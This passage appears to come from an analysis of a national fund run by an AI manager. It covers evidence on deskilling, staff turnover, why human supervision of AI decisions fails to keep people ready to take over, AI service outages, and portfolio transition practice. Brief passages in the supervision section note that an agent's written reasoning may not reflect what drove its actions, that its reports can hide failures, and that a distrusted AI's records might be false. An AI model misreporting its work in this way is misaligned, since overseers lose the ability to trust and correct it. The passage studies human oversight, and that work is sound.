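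A similar loop operates among managers. The software let the firm do more work with the same staff, so its managers saw no reason to spend time maintaining a skill that nobody seemed to need. They encouraged accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they never assessed the accountants' skill at the task. The team leader later admitted that nobody had recognised the danger while the software was working.

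The software had a help function that explained how it reached its results, but the accountants rarely opened it. The researchers suggest that simply having it made the accountants more comfortable relying on the software, since they could look up an explanation if they needed one. An AI manager that wrote a clear explanation of every trade could have the same effect on a fund's staff.

The researchers built this model to fit the one firm, then showed it to other professional accountants, who found it useful and relevant to their own work. Their response makes the loops plausible but doesn't measure how strong they are, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say exactly when skills erode. As a practical substitute for measuring skill, they suggest asking whether staff know what steps the system carries out, keep up with the rules, and check the results.

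A fund would need a substitute of this kind, because investment returns are a very poor measure of skill. Suppose a human team's choices add an average of 0.1 percentage points a year to the fund's return, and this figure typically varies by 0.3 points from year to year. After T years, the uncertainty in the team's average result is 0.3 divided by the square root of T. It would take 36 years for the 0.1 points to be twice this uncertainty, a common minimum for telling skill from luck. If the team lost its skill entirely, a few years of results would hardly show it.

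The researchers also point out that the loss of skill adds to the hold-up problem by giving the software supplier more bargaining power. When a ministry first signs a contract for an AI manager, its own staff are a credible alternative. With each renewal they become less credible, and both the ministry and the supplier can see this.

### What experiments have measured

Few studies have measured people's skills before and after they used AI. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, but most of the existing evidence does come from medicine, education and aviation.

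The best-known measurement of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced the tool, and in 22.4 percent when they worked without it afterwards. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

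The study had no control group, so another change over the same period, such as in the mix of patients, might explain part of the fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the fall as a signal that needs further testing and finds that the research so far does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

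| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what we would expect by chance.

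The trial can't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and a rise to about 31 percent. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14. The tool also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

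Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill could therefore disappear once the tool is gone. If so, a fund's replacement team would regain its skill simply by working without the AI.

Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that doctors at a Japanese hospital were still as good at detecting adenomas without AI three years after the hospital introduced an AI tool, and that those who were already good at it kept improving. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors also improve with time and practice, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and over three years this improvement could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

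The doctors in these studies all kept doing colonoscopies. Even with AI, they steered the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove. The staff of a fund with an AI manager would stop choosing investments altogether, perhaps for ten years. Even if the colonoscopy studies found no loss of skill, they would be weak evidence about people who had given up the task.

Studies of learning are closer to never-skilling, where people don't acquire a skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave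 hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That half finished about two minutes faster, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write all the code.

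Both experiments are randomised, so the AI tools very probably caused the differences. But they covered short periods and measured what people had just learned, not what they could do years later. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, conclude from their reading of the research that no study has yet established a lasting decline after people stop using AI. Never-skilling at a fund requires less evidence than this, because a new employee who has never managed a portfolio can be unable to manage one without any decline in skill.

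### Which skills fade first, and how fast

A study of airline pilots suggests which skills may fade first when work is automated. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

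The study is small, and it didn't test the same pilots before they began using automation. If the pattern holds for funds, an owner could easily misjudge whether former portfolio managers are ready to take over. The managers might still be able to place an order or read a balance sheet, which are the easiest skills to demonstrate. They might find it much harder to work out where the portfolio stands, what is due next, and which figure on the screen is wrong, as a replacement team would need to do on its first morning.

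*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur and colleagues, 1998), the standard reference on how fast unused skills fade, combined 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost no skill within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who began in the middle of the group would by then score lower than about 92 percent of the group did at the start. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that require accuracy than on tasks that require speed.

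Fund management is a mental task that requires accuracy, so on this evidence it is one of the more vulnerable skills. But the figure probably overstates the loss for a veteran. Many of the studies in the review taught people a new task and tested them later, while a portfolio manager with 15 years' experience has kept practising long after first getting it right, which makes skills last longer. A fund should probably expect substantial loss within a year or two among recently trained staff, and slower loss among veterans. No study has measured skill loss in portfolio managers who handed their work to an AI.

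Some of a veteran's knowledge would also become outdated, even if they forgot none of it. Over ten years, for example, tax treaties change, trading venues open and close, and company managers retire.

### Ten years of staff turnover

People also leave, and this effect is easier to calculate. If a fund starts with N experienced managers and loses a share q of them each year without training replacements, N × (1 − q)^t remain after t years. The table shows how many remain out of 100.

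| Yearly turnover | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 60 | 36 |
| 10% | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 15% | 44 | 20 | 4 |

With turnover of 10 percent a year, half of the 100 managers have left in less than seven years, and about 35 remain after ten. The worked example needs 60 people to choose investments. The fund would fall just short of that after five years, with about 59 of the original managers left, even if those who stayed had forgotten nothing.

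The fund might still employ 100 people with the title of portfolio manager, since it would have replaced each person who left. An owner that counted staff would see no change, but 65 of the 100 would be newcomers who had learned to work with the AI manager.

The best managers may also leave first, because an AI manager removes the part of the job that attracted them. Suppose that half of the 100 are keen investors who now leave at 20 percent a year, while the other half leave at 5 percent. After ten years about 35 would remain, as before, but only five would be keen investors.

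Turnover also removes the people who can teach new portfolio managers, who normally learn by doing small parts of the job next to someone who does all of it. At NBIM, AI already does much of the preparation for company meetings. Some of that work was probably drudgery, but some probably taught junior staff how to assess a company. When the last people who have managed money without AI retire, their successors will have nobody inside the fund to learn from.

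The owner could hire managers from outside. This works well as long as other funds still employ and train human managers, as many do today. But if most large funds adopt AI managers, they will all depend on the same pool of people without training new ones, and a fault in a widely used model could force them all to hire from it in the same week.

### What the fund can afford to forget

Losing skills is part of what makes automation worthwhile. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see no problem in losing a skill that technology has made truly obsolete, such as cursive writing once people type, or shifting gears by hand once cars have automatic transmissions. Keeping up such a skill takes time away from learning something more useful. The accounting manager at the Finnish firm valued the knowledge his staff had regained, but he still favored automation because profit margins were thin and doing the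 work by hand took so much time.

The same is true in medicine. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which an AI tool raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. This gain is more than twice as large as the loss in the Polish study, although the two studies covered different patients. A clinic where the tool always works would do better to use it, even if its doctors become somewhat worse at working without it.

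Automation can also create new skills. In their review of earlier research, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study in which workers knew less about their task after automation but more about the system that performed it, and the two effects offset each other. An employee who knows how to question an AI manager, spot patterns in its behavior and write it better instructions has a valuable skill, but that skill loses most of its value if the system is shut down.

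Whether a skill is obsolete therefore depends on what tools will still be available when the skill is needed. People can safely lose handwriting because thousands of firms make keyboards and no single event would stop them all. A fund's staff can safely lose a skill if ordinary software, from someone other than the AI manager's supplier, could do the task during a takeover. They then only need to know how to operate that software and recognise an absurd result.

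Much of the daily work passes this test. Nobody at a fund needs to calculate the interest on a bond by hand, confirm thousands of trades by telephone or work out the weights of a 7,000-company index on paper. Conventional programs did these jobs long before today's AI systems existed. But the fund must keep such programs working and independent of the AI manager, and it must retain a few people who know how to use them.

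Many people would call picking shares the central skill of fund management, but the worked example allows 12 months without it. An owner content to follow an index could let most of this skill go and accept a lower return if its AI manager had been beating the market. It would then depend on the AI manager for that extra return, and it should make that choice knowingly, because rebuilding a team of 60 would take years.

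Other skills can't be replaced by an index or a simple program. Someone has to know all of the fund's obligations, including those the AI manager handles without mentioning them, and be able to compare the custodian's records with the fund's own and work out which is wrong. Office buildings and wind farms have no daily market price, so the fund needs people who can value them and negotiate with co-owners. When a takeover vote is contested, someone has to weigh the arguments and defend the decision to the ministry. The owner also needs someone who can judge whether the next manager, human or AI, is competent, a skill that is hard to keep without some experience of managing money.

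Several of these tasks are rare, which makes the skills for them especially easy to lose. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that professional work consists of many separate tasks, and that workers can lose skill at the less frequent ones without noticing. A fund may go years without a disputed margin call or a partner's bankruptcy. Staff would get little practice at handling these events even without an AI manager, and none if the AI handled them.

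The list of things staff must be able to do grows with the fund's share of the economy. If the fund owns 60 percent of every company in the country, its staff have to be able to choose good directors and decide which new firms to fund on the day the AI manager stops. They can't do either by following an index. There might be nobody outside the fund with recent experience of these tasks, because the AI manager would have been making most of these decisions for the whole country.

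## Why supervising the AI does not prepare people to take over

An owner worried about lost skills might require a person to approve every important decision the AI manager makes, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. Staff would then see each trade before it happens and could reject a bad one, but this would not prepare them to run the fund themselves.

People who approve the AI manager's decisions would be better prepared to take over than people who had never dealt with it. But approving a decision is a much smaller job than making one. To make a decision, someone has to notice that one is due, gather information, think of the options, choose one and carry it out. The AI manager would do all of this, and the approver would only judge whether its choice looked reasonable.

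### The jobs automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. She explained that automation leaves operators with two jobs. They watch the automatic system for failures, and when it fails they either take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than the work operators did before automation. Something has usually gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions. This calls for above-average skill and a lighter workload, but the operator is out of practice and has extra work correcting clumsy actions. The operator also can't easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the original fault or their own mistake. Similarly, if a fund manager sold a large block of shares on her first day back and the price fell sharply, she couldn't easily tell whether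 she had sold too fast or other traders had heard that the AI manager was down.

Bainbridge thought people could not fully monitor an automated system. A company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people, so nobody can check those decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and it is unclear how a human should do that if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

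If an AI manager beat human portfolio managers, its supervisors would face this puzzle every day. Rejecting every proposal they disagreed with would lose the extra return the owner was paying for, while approving proposals they didn't understand would add nothing.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on earlier studies and examples from plants and cockpits. Other researchers later tested parts of it in experiments.

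### Missing the rare error

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

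The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed. When participants only had to watch the systems, they caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

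This suggests that complacency depends partly on what else people have to do. A fund could therefore improve supervision by giving supervisors no other duties. However, each session lasted only half an hour, and a fund's supervisors would have to stay alert for years. According to older research that Bainbridge cites, people can keep watching a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour.

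Suppose an AI manager submits 400 decisions a day to five supervisors, who each review for six hours a day. Each supervisor gets 80 decisions and has four and a half minutes for each. If one decision in 10,000 contains a serious error, a supervisor will see one about every six months. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.99 percent of the time, and would look almost the same in the fund's records as a careful colleague.

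Asking supervisors to sign a form or write down a reason wouldn't solve this. Plants used to make operators keep a log for the same purpose, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

### Taking over without knowing what is going on

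A supervisor who notices the failure still needs to know the current state of the system. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening and understanding what it means. People lose it when they stop controlling a system, even if the information is still on their screen.

Bainbridge argues that people need more than the information on a screen to take over. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which they need for their next actions. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once after a failure must do so with minimal information.

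Drivers of automated cars have a similar problem. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, concludes that drivers who do other things while the car drives itself have worse situation awareness than people driving by hand.

To take over a fund, people would need to know why the AI manager holds more of one company than the index does, which large sale it has half finished, and what it has told a company's board. If the AI manager's holdings differed from the index in 1,500 companies, and a person needed 20 minutes to understand each case, the review would take 500 hours, or more than six working days for ten people. They could cancel open orders without this knowledge, but would need it to decide which shares to sell if the fund had to raise cash.

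A fund has an advantage over a driver because it can usually take those six days. But this depends on good records. If the owner shut down the AI manager out of distrust, the reasons the AI left on file might be false, and people who had read them every day for years would know only what was in the file.

The workload also jumps when people take over. In the example above, five supervisors handled 400 decisions a day. If a person needs two hours to make such a decision from scratch, the same work would take 100 people. Even if the fund dropped nine decisions out of ten, it would need ten people, twice the number of supervisors. If the shutdown came during a market crash, the number of urgent decisions would also rise.

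Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap. A fund can stop most new trading almost as easily, but it can't stop margin calls or payments to citizens.

### How much automation is too much

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether these problems get worse as automation does more of the work. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated Kendall's tau, a number between −1 and +1 that is positive if a measure tends to rise with automation and negative if it tends to fall. The p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect.

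| What the researchers measured | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation failed and people took over | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload as people reported it | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation was associated with better results while everything worked and worse results when people had to take over. The second finding is less certain because only nine of the 18 experiments measured it, and people did worse after more automation in five of those nine.

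Onnasch and colleagues divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. People were most likely to have trouble once automation went beyond analysis and helped to choose the action. NBIM uses AI mainly to gather and analyse information, whereas an AI manager would also choose actions. NBIM's people cope well with AI today, but this is weak evidence that they could take over from an AI manager.

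The experiments used simplified tasks, and researchers disagree about what they imply for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable, but they doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in a complex system. Managing a national fund is complex, so the size of the effect might not carry over, but the direction probably does because it fits Bainbridge's explanation.

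### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents make the supervisor's job harder because they take many steps on their own and produce a lot of text about each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who oversee these agents. Many agents ask the user for permission before continuing. After enough of these requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the researchers call approval fatigue.

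The most relevant evidence in the review concerns programmers. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers who oversaw coding agents saved time by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and by assuming that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. The developers also became so distant from the code that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems.

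A fund supervisor could easily take the same shortcuts. An automatic test can show that a trade is within the mandate's risk limits, but the trade might still be a poor investment. A supervisor who had relied on the limits for years would have little practice in judging whether a permitted trade is a good one.

Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. A specialist in shares who approves currency hedges would be working just outside their field, as would most supervisors at a fund that used a small team to oversee everything the AI manager did.

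An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can hide failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may make later systems worse, since developers often train AI systems on human feedback. A careless approval could then teach the next version that a mistake was acceptable.

The paper is a position paper, and its evidence is mixed. Some comes from self-reports and some from studies of chatbots, which are easier to supervise than agents. Most of it concerns how well people review work while the AI is running. Running a fund without the AI is harder, so poor reviewing suggests that a supervisor is not ready to take over, but good reviewing would not prove that they are.

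### Trading during ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT has repeatedly failed during trading hours, which gives some evidence of what happens when people lose access to AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that US share trading volume fell significantly during these outages.

The researchers studied eight major outages between February and August 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from their university, reports that the outages lasted between 18 minutes and four hours and averaged about two hours. Chong puts the fall in trading volume at roughly 10 percent of the average, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another article from the university, puts it at roughly 6 percent. Both falls are large for such short interruptions, but the difference is a reason not to rely on either number.

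Professional investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest new information. Trading volume fell about 30 minutes after an outage began, whereas it would have fallen immediately if ChatGPT had been placing the trades. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade often.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined how individual investors traded during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, using 2,340 stocks that they trade actively. It compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same minutes on the five previous trading days. Individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and their number of trades by 6.3 percent. Some of them probably switched to other AI tools, in which case their reliance on AI is greater than these declines indicate.

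*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses the outages to study hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors. The researchers couldn't observe which funds were using ChatGPT, so they inferred it. They asked ChatGPT questions about companies' conference calls with investors, then measured how much better its answers explained each fund's quarterly trades than ordinary financial data did alone.

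Funds at the 75th percentile of this measure earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risk would predict) 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than funds at the 25th percentile. The advantage was much weaker in periods with more ChatGPT outages, which supports the idea that ChatGPT caused it. Another version of *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates the gain from adopting AI at 2 to 4 percentage points.

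The inference is open to doubt because, on this measure, 19 percent of hedge funds began using generative AI in 2022, but ChatGPT only became public on 30 November that year. The researchers note that developers could use the underlying model from March. For a national fund, the more relevant result may be that companies other than hedge funds earned no significant extra return from AI. A fund that stays close to an index is more like those companies than like a hedge fund, so it might lose little by doing without AI for a while.

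The outages show that investors had come to rely on ChatGPT within months of its release, but not that they couldn't work without it. Someone who expects a tool back within two hours can sensibly wait, and most trading continued anyway. A 10 percent fall could mean that a tenth of trading stopped or that a fifth of it halved, and the data don't distinguish between the two. A fund whose AI manager was gone for a month couldn't just wait, so two-hour outages don't show what its staff would do.

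The effect of an outage also looks smaller when investors can switch to another model. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) explains that Lu, Xu and Vulicevic address this by separating severe outages at one provider from outages at several, using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025. They measure how share prices respond to news when an outage lasts past the market's close. This method is a better test of reliance on AI as a whole, but it does not show whether any particular firm could manage its portfolio.

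### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The longest interruption that researchers have studied in detail began on 31 March 2023, when OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT from Italy after the Italian data protection authority ruled that the service broke privacy law. OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, which usually means traders are less sure what a share is worth. This gap narrowed in He's study of short outages, so the effects of losing AI for a few hours may not predict the effects of losing it for a month.

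The analysts are very unlikely to have lost their skills, since ChatGPT had been public for only four months, but they still seem to have been slower without it. A fund that lost its AI manager after ten years would face this slowdown in addition to any loss of skill.

Bertomeu and colleagues also found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI fell about 9 percent behind those of similar European companies. This figure measures investors' expectations, not the work that went undone. The shares didn't recover in the two months after the ban ended, perhaps because investors feared more regulation. The ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

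Programmers coped better. Their output recovered after a few days, while searches rose for tools that get around the ban by hiding a user's location. Employees of listed companies had less freedom to do this, and a national fund could hardly evade its own government's order.

### Losing AI services in 2026

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could fall back on an older Anthropic model. According to Lee, Cheng similarly thinks fears that an outage would shut down the market are unwarranted, because large financial institutions use several AI tools and can switch between them.

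Switching to another AI model became much harder on 3 September 2026, when outages of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Claude and Grok began failing shortly after 9:25 a.m. in New York, minutes before the stock exchange opened, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. All three were back by 1:07 p.m. The failures also affected Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that a fund's staff might use to build a replacement for a missing system.

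Google reported no problem with Gemini, though outside monitoring showed a shorter period of failures there too. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, found no public evidence of a common cause. The outages may have been unrelated, or customers who left one service may have overloaded the next. If overload was the cause, a fund's backup supplier would be least dependable when many other customers needed it too.

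Short disruptions have become common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of user complaints about four AI apps. The analysis counts a disruption day whenever an app receives more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the increase may come from having more users to complain. Still, Claude, which many of NBIM's staff rely on, had a disruption on more than four days in ten that quarter.

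### Whether better explanations would help

Mitchell and colleagues think supervisors fail in large part because their tools are bad. They want developers to build interfaces that help people recover their situation awareness, and to add pauses at important decisions so that users stop and think. They want employers to rotate supervisors, protect their skills in the underlying work and teach them to recognise fatigue.

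Some of what helps people supervise the AI manager would also help them take over from it. For example, the fund could require the AI to write a short daily note listing its open orders, its promises to companies and the reasons for its largest positions, and could store the notes with the custodian. A new team could read them in a day instead of spending a week working out the same things. The notes would work well after a planned replacement or a sudden loss of service, but if the AI had been shut down because people no longer trusted it, the team would have to check every line.

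Supervisors might also lose their interface when the AI manager is shut down. Bainbridge worried about operators who were highly practised at using computer displays and then lost them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to show the most important information on separate equipment. For a fund, this would mean supervisors regularly working from the custodian's records and the brokers' own lists of orders.

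A more basic limit of explanations is that they help a person judge decisions the AI manager has already made, whereas whoever replaces it has to make new ones. A supervisor could read 80 excellent explanations a day for years without ever making a decision from scratch. The accountants at the Finnish firm could look up how their software reached its results, but they rarely did.

Supervisors who wanted to follow every decision would also slow the AI manager down. Bainbridge observed that the computer would have to use methods and speeds that people can follow, even when others were more efficient. An owner could accept this for the few decisions that matter most, such as contested takeovers, but would give up some of the benefit of having an AI manager.

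Supervisors would learn more if they made their own choice before seeing the AI manager's. This should also make them better reviewers, since Mitchell and colleagues report that people tend to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. But the fund would pay for the same work twice. At two hours per decision, doing this for a tenth of the 400 daily decisions would take ten full-time people. In an experiment by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

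The fund would also usually follow the AI manager's choices instead of the ten people's, so they would seldom see how their own choices turned out. Knowing this, they would have less reason to choose carefully. For the same salaries, the owner could give them a small part of the fund to manage themselves.

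## Handing the portfolio to a new manager

Even if an owner's staff are well prepared, they still have to take control of the portfolio from whoever holds it. Pension funds often do this when they replace outside managers. For larger changes, many hire a transition manager, a firm that specialises in moving portfolios between managers. *Transition Management* (Daigneau, Malone and Benham, 2026) describes current practice and was written for Meketa, a firm that advises American pension funds. A national fund would go through much the same steps to replace an AI manager.

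### Taking control of the accounts

The owner first ends the old manager's authority to trade. The custodian, brokers and banks each keep a list of who may give them instructions, and the owner tells them to remove the old manager from their lists. When the change is planned, some owners stop the old manager's trading a few days early. Daigneau and colleagues explain that a manager's incentives may shift once it knows it is leaving. An AI manager might not become careless for this reason, but stopping trades early also makes the portfolio much easier to check because its holdings no longer change.

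The team then compares the old manager's list of holdings with the custodian's. Many differences are harmless. For example, a trade agreed yesterday is already in the manager's records but reaches the custodian's only after settlement. Someone still has to explain each difference before trading starts, or the new manager might sell shares that the fund doesn't own.

The handover is quick if accounts, contracts and signing powers are all in the fund's own name, because only the people who sign for the fund change. If shares are in the manager's name, the fund has to ask each share registry to record a new holder. Contracts in the manager's name need novation, in which all the parties agree to replace one of them with someone else. A bank that doesn't like the new party can refuse or ask for better terms. A national fund can avoid most of this work by keeping everything out of the name of the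 AI manager's supplier.

Choosing a permanent manager often takes months, and someone has to look after the portfolio meanwhile. Russell Investments' *Interim management*, a brochure for a service the firm sells, compares the options. The owner can leave the old manager in place, or tell it to maintain the portfolio without making new investment choices. Either way, the old manager stays in charge, so neither option would suit an owner that distrusts its AI manager. The owner can also switch the portfolio to tracking an index, but will pay trading costs twice if the next manager picks shares. Russell recommends an interim manager, who reduces the portfolio's largest risks and runs it until the permanent manager is ready.

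One of Russell's examples is AJO Partners, an investment firm that announced in October 2020 that it would close at the end of the year. Seven of its clients hired Russell. Their portfolios had a tracking error of about 4 percent, meaning their returns typically differed from the index by about 4 percentage points a year. Russell reduced this to about 1.75 percent by trading 15 percent of the portfolio, at an estimated cost of 0.125 percent of its value. Going all the way to the index would have cost an estimated 0.34 percentage points more.

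These figures are rough. The margin of error on the cost, 0.142 points either way, is larger than the cost itself, and Russell dates the start of the work to July 2020, three months before AJO announced its closure. The approach still makes sense for a fund that has lost its AI manager, because a few large bets often account for much of a portfolio's risk. A team can reduce those first without touching the thousands of small differences from the index.

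### Keeping some holdings and trading the rest

The new manager marks the holdings it would have bought anyway. The custodian can move these to the new manager's account without selling them, in an in-kind transfer, so the fund only has to trade the difference between the two portfolios. As a share of the portfolio, the amount it must sell is ½ × Σ|new weight − old weight|, summed over every holding in either portfolio. For example, if a portfolio has 50, 30 and 20 percent in three companies and the new manager wants 40, 40 and 20 percent, the fund must sell shares in the first company worth 10 percent of the portfolio and buy the same amount of the second.

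Suppose the $2 trillion fund in the worked example has $1.4 trillion in shares, and its new manager wants to replace 10 percent of them. The fund must sell $140 billion of shares and buy $140 billion of others. At its usual pace of $4 billion a day, this takes 70 trading days, and if each trade costs 0.2 percent of its value, it costs $560 million. If the fund instead sold all its shares and the new manager started from cash, it would have to trade $2.8 trillion, which would take 700 trading days and cost $5.6 billion. According to Daigneau and colleagues, many investors used to tell the dismissed manager to sell everything and send the cash to its successor.

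Advisers disagree about whether the new manager should do the trading. Daigneau and colleagues think it has good reason to trade carefully, because the cost will affect its own results. Webster (2019), in *Top Ten Tips For Transition Management*, points out that new managers are expert at buying what they want but not necessarily at selling what they don't. He adds that they usually start measuring their performance only once their preferred portfolio is in place, so the cost of getting there doesn't count against them. Webster's firm sold advice on transitions, but Daigneau and colleagues also describe a settling-in period before measurement begins, which supports his point about measurement. An owner can include the cost by measuring performance from the first day, whoever does the trading.

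In agency execution, a transition manager trades on the owner's behalf, and the owner bears the risk that prices move. In principal execution, the manager guarantees the owner a total value for the portfolio and charges for taking that risk. Suppose a $10 billion trade would cost $20 million on average under agency execution, but could cost anything from nothing to $60 million. If a bank offers to do it for a fixed $35 million, the owner would pay $15 million more than the average cost in exchange for certainty. A small pension fund might accept this, but a national fund can usually absorb the risk, and few banks could guarantee the value of a trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

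Both methods create conflicts of interest. Principal execution makes it hard for the owner to see what it is paying. Agency firms often earn more when they trade more, so they have a reason to sell holdings the fund could have kept.

Transition managers also try to keep their plans secret, because other traders who know that a large sale is coming can sell first and push the price down. They often tell brokers only what types of securities are involved. Secrecy would be much harder for a national fund, since the shutdown of its AI manager would be widely reported. If the fund publishes its holdings, traders could also guess what it was likely to sell.

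A fund can use futures, contracts that rise and fall with an index, to avoid rushing its share trades. IPE, a pensions magazine, described around 2000 how the American bank State Street would move a client from British to American shares. It would start by selling futures on the main British index and buying futures on the main American one, then close them gradually as it traded the shares themselves. The client would get the return on American shares from the first day. However, futures require margin payments, which are among the first deadlines a team that has just taken over has to meet.

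### Measuring the cost

The usual measure of a transition is the implementation shortfall, which is the return the new portfolio would have earned if the fund had switched to it instantly and at no cost, minus the return the fund actually earned. Daigneau and colleagues illustrate it with a $500 million portfolio.

| Portfolio | Value at the end | Return |
|---|---|---|
| New portfolio, if the switch were instant and free | $505.00 million | 1.00% |
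| What the fund achieved | $502.85 million | 0.57% |
| Old portfolio, if left alone | $505.75 million | 1.15% |

The shortfall is 1.00 − 0.57 = 0.43 percent, or $2.15 million. It includes commissions and taxes, the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of the fund's own trades on prices, and price changes while it waited to trade. The same percentage of a $2 trillion fund would be $8.6 billion, though a fund that kept most of its holdings should lose a much smaller share.

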